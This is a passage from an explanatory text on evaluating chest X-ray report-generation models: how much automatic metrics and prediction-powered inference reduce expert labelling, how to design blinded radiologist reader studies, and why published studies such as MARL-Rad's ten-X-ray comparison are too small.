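Chaganty and colleagues measured a $\gamma$ of 1.00 for ratings of the overall quality of news summaries and 0.95 for the correctness of answers. At $\gamma = 1$, even a perfect metric would only halve the number of labels needed, because the noise in the experts' ratings remains. With real metrics, they saved only 7 to 13 per cent of the labels, and they proved that no other unbiased method can guarantee a larger saving without further assumptions.

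They also tried to reduce labelling costs by having annotators correct summaries instead of rating them, which lowered $\gamma$ from 1.00 to 0.36. But a correction cost about $0.40 and a rating about $0.15. By the formula for simple averages, corrections would require 32 per cent fewer labels but cost about 80 per cent more for the same relative precision. For radiology reports, the extra cost may be worthwhile because a radiologist's corrections also show which statements were wrong.

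A metric will usually save fewer labels when comparing the same model before and after training, the comparison that matters most here, than when estimating one model's average quality. If radiologists compare two reports on each X-ray, the difficulty of the X-ray largely cancels out, so the relevant correlation is the one within cases. At GREEN's estimated within-case correlation of 0.37 and a $\gamma$ of 1, a developer would need 466 labels instead of 500, a saving of 7 per cent.

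*Prediction-powered inference*, a newer family of methods, extends the same idea beyond averages to quantities such as medians and regression coefficients, with valid confidence intervals. Its basic form applies the metric's correction in full, with a slope of 1, while later versions estimate the slope from the data. These methods all correct an estimate for a whole set of reports. Because they can't determine which of two reports on one X-ray is better, they improve the evaluation of a trained model but don't correct the labels it was trained on.

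### Reader studies

The most convincing test is a *reader study*, in which specialists judge reports while viewing the images. The CLARITY study is a good model for the basic procedure. Its two radiologists had the original image files and the reason for the examination, and were told to judge each report against the images. However, they also knew which report was the original. A developer can avoid this by including the original report among the candidates without identifying it.

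Blinding is equally important when readers compare a model's reports from before and after training. They should see the reports in random order, with nothing to indicate which version wrote each one. Perfect blinding may be impossible if training has made the reports noticeably longer or shorter, so it helps to ask readers afterwards to guess which version wrote each report. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, their preferences may reflect what they expect of each version.

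Several readers are necessary because each has habits that persist from case to case, but having all of them read every report wastes effort. Suppose a developer can collect 300 readings, and the noise in a single reading has the same variance as the true differences between reports. An average over 300 reports read once then has half the variance of an average over 100 reports read three times. A sensible compromise is to divide most of the reports among the readers and give all of them a shared subset to measure how often they agree.

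The study should ask readers for an overall preference and separately count errors by the harm they could do. If training makes 95 reports in 100 slightly clearer but causes a missed pneumothorax in the other five, readers may prefer the trained version almost every time. Counting serious errors requires a large sample, because even if readers find none in 300 reports, a true rate of 1 per cent remains plausible.

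Detecting a preference between two similar models also requires more cases than most studies have used. A study needs about 195 independent comparisons for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a preference if readers choose the trained model 60 per cent of the time, and about 780 if they choose it 55 per cent of the time.

Published reader studies fall well short of this. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a reader study of MARL-Rad, a system trained with reinforcement learning. Six physicians compared its reports with the radiologists' originals on 10 X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR test set. They saw each image with its two reports, which were unlabelled and in random order. They rated completeness, correctness, conciseness, readability and clinical usefulness on a five-point comparative scale, then voted for the better report. The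 overall vote was almost even, slightly favouring MARL-Rad.

The paper takes this as a sign that the system's gains do not merely reflect overfitting to automatic metrics. The design is good, but ten X-rays are far too few to support that conclusion. If each physician voted on every X-ray, there were 60 votes. Treating them as independent gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If physicians tend to agree about a given X-ray, the margin could approach 31 points. The study also compared MARL-Rad only with the original reports, so the same system might have done just as well before reinforcement learning.

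The expert evaluation of ARIVE has the same gap, and CheXalign's before-and-after comparison covered only three X-rays. No larger published study seems to have had radiologists compare a report-writing model before and after training on a metric, with the images in view.

There also doesn't seem to be a direct comparison between preference pairs labelled by a metric and pairs labelled by radiologists. This experiment would be affordable. A team could use one model to generate two reports for each of 2,000 X-rays and have radiologists choose the better report in each pair, which would take about 67 hours at two minutes per pair. The team would then train three copies of the model: one on the radiologists' choices, one on the metric's choices for the same pairs, and one on the metric's choices for the whole archive. Comparing the first two copies in a blinded reader study would show how much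 worse the model performs when the metric replaces radiologists on the same number of labels. Comparing the first with the third would show whether a much larger number of cheap labels makes up for the loss.
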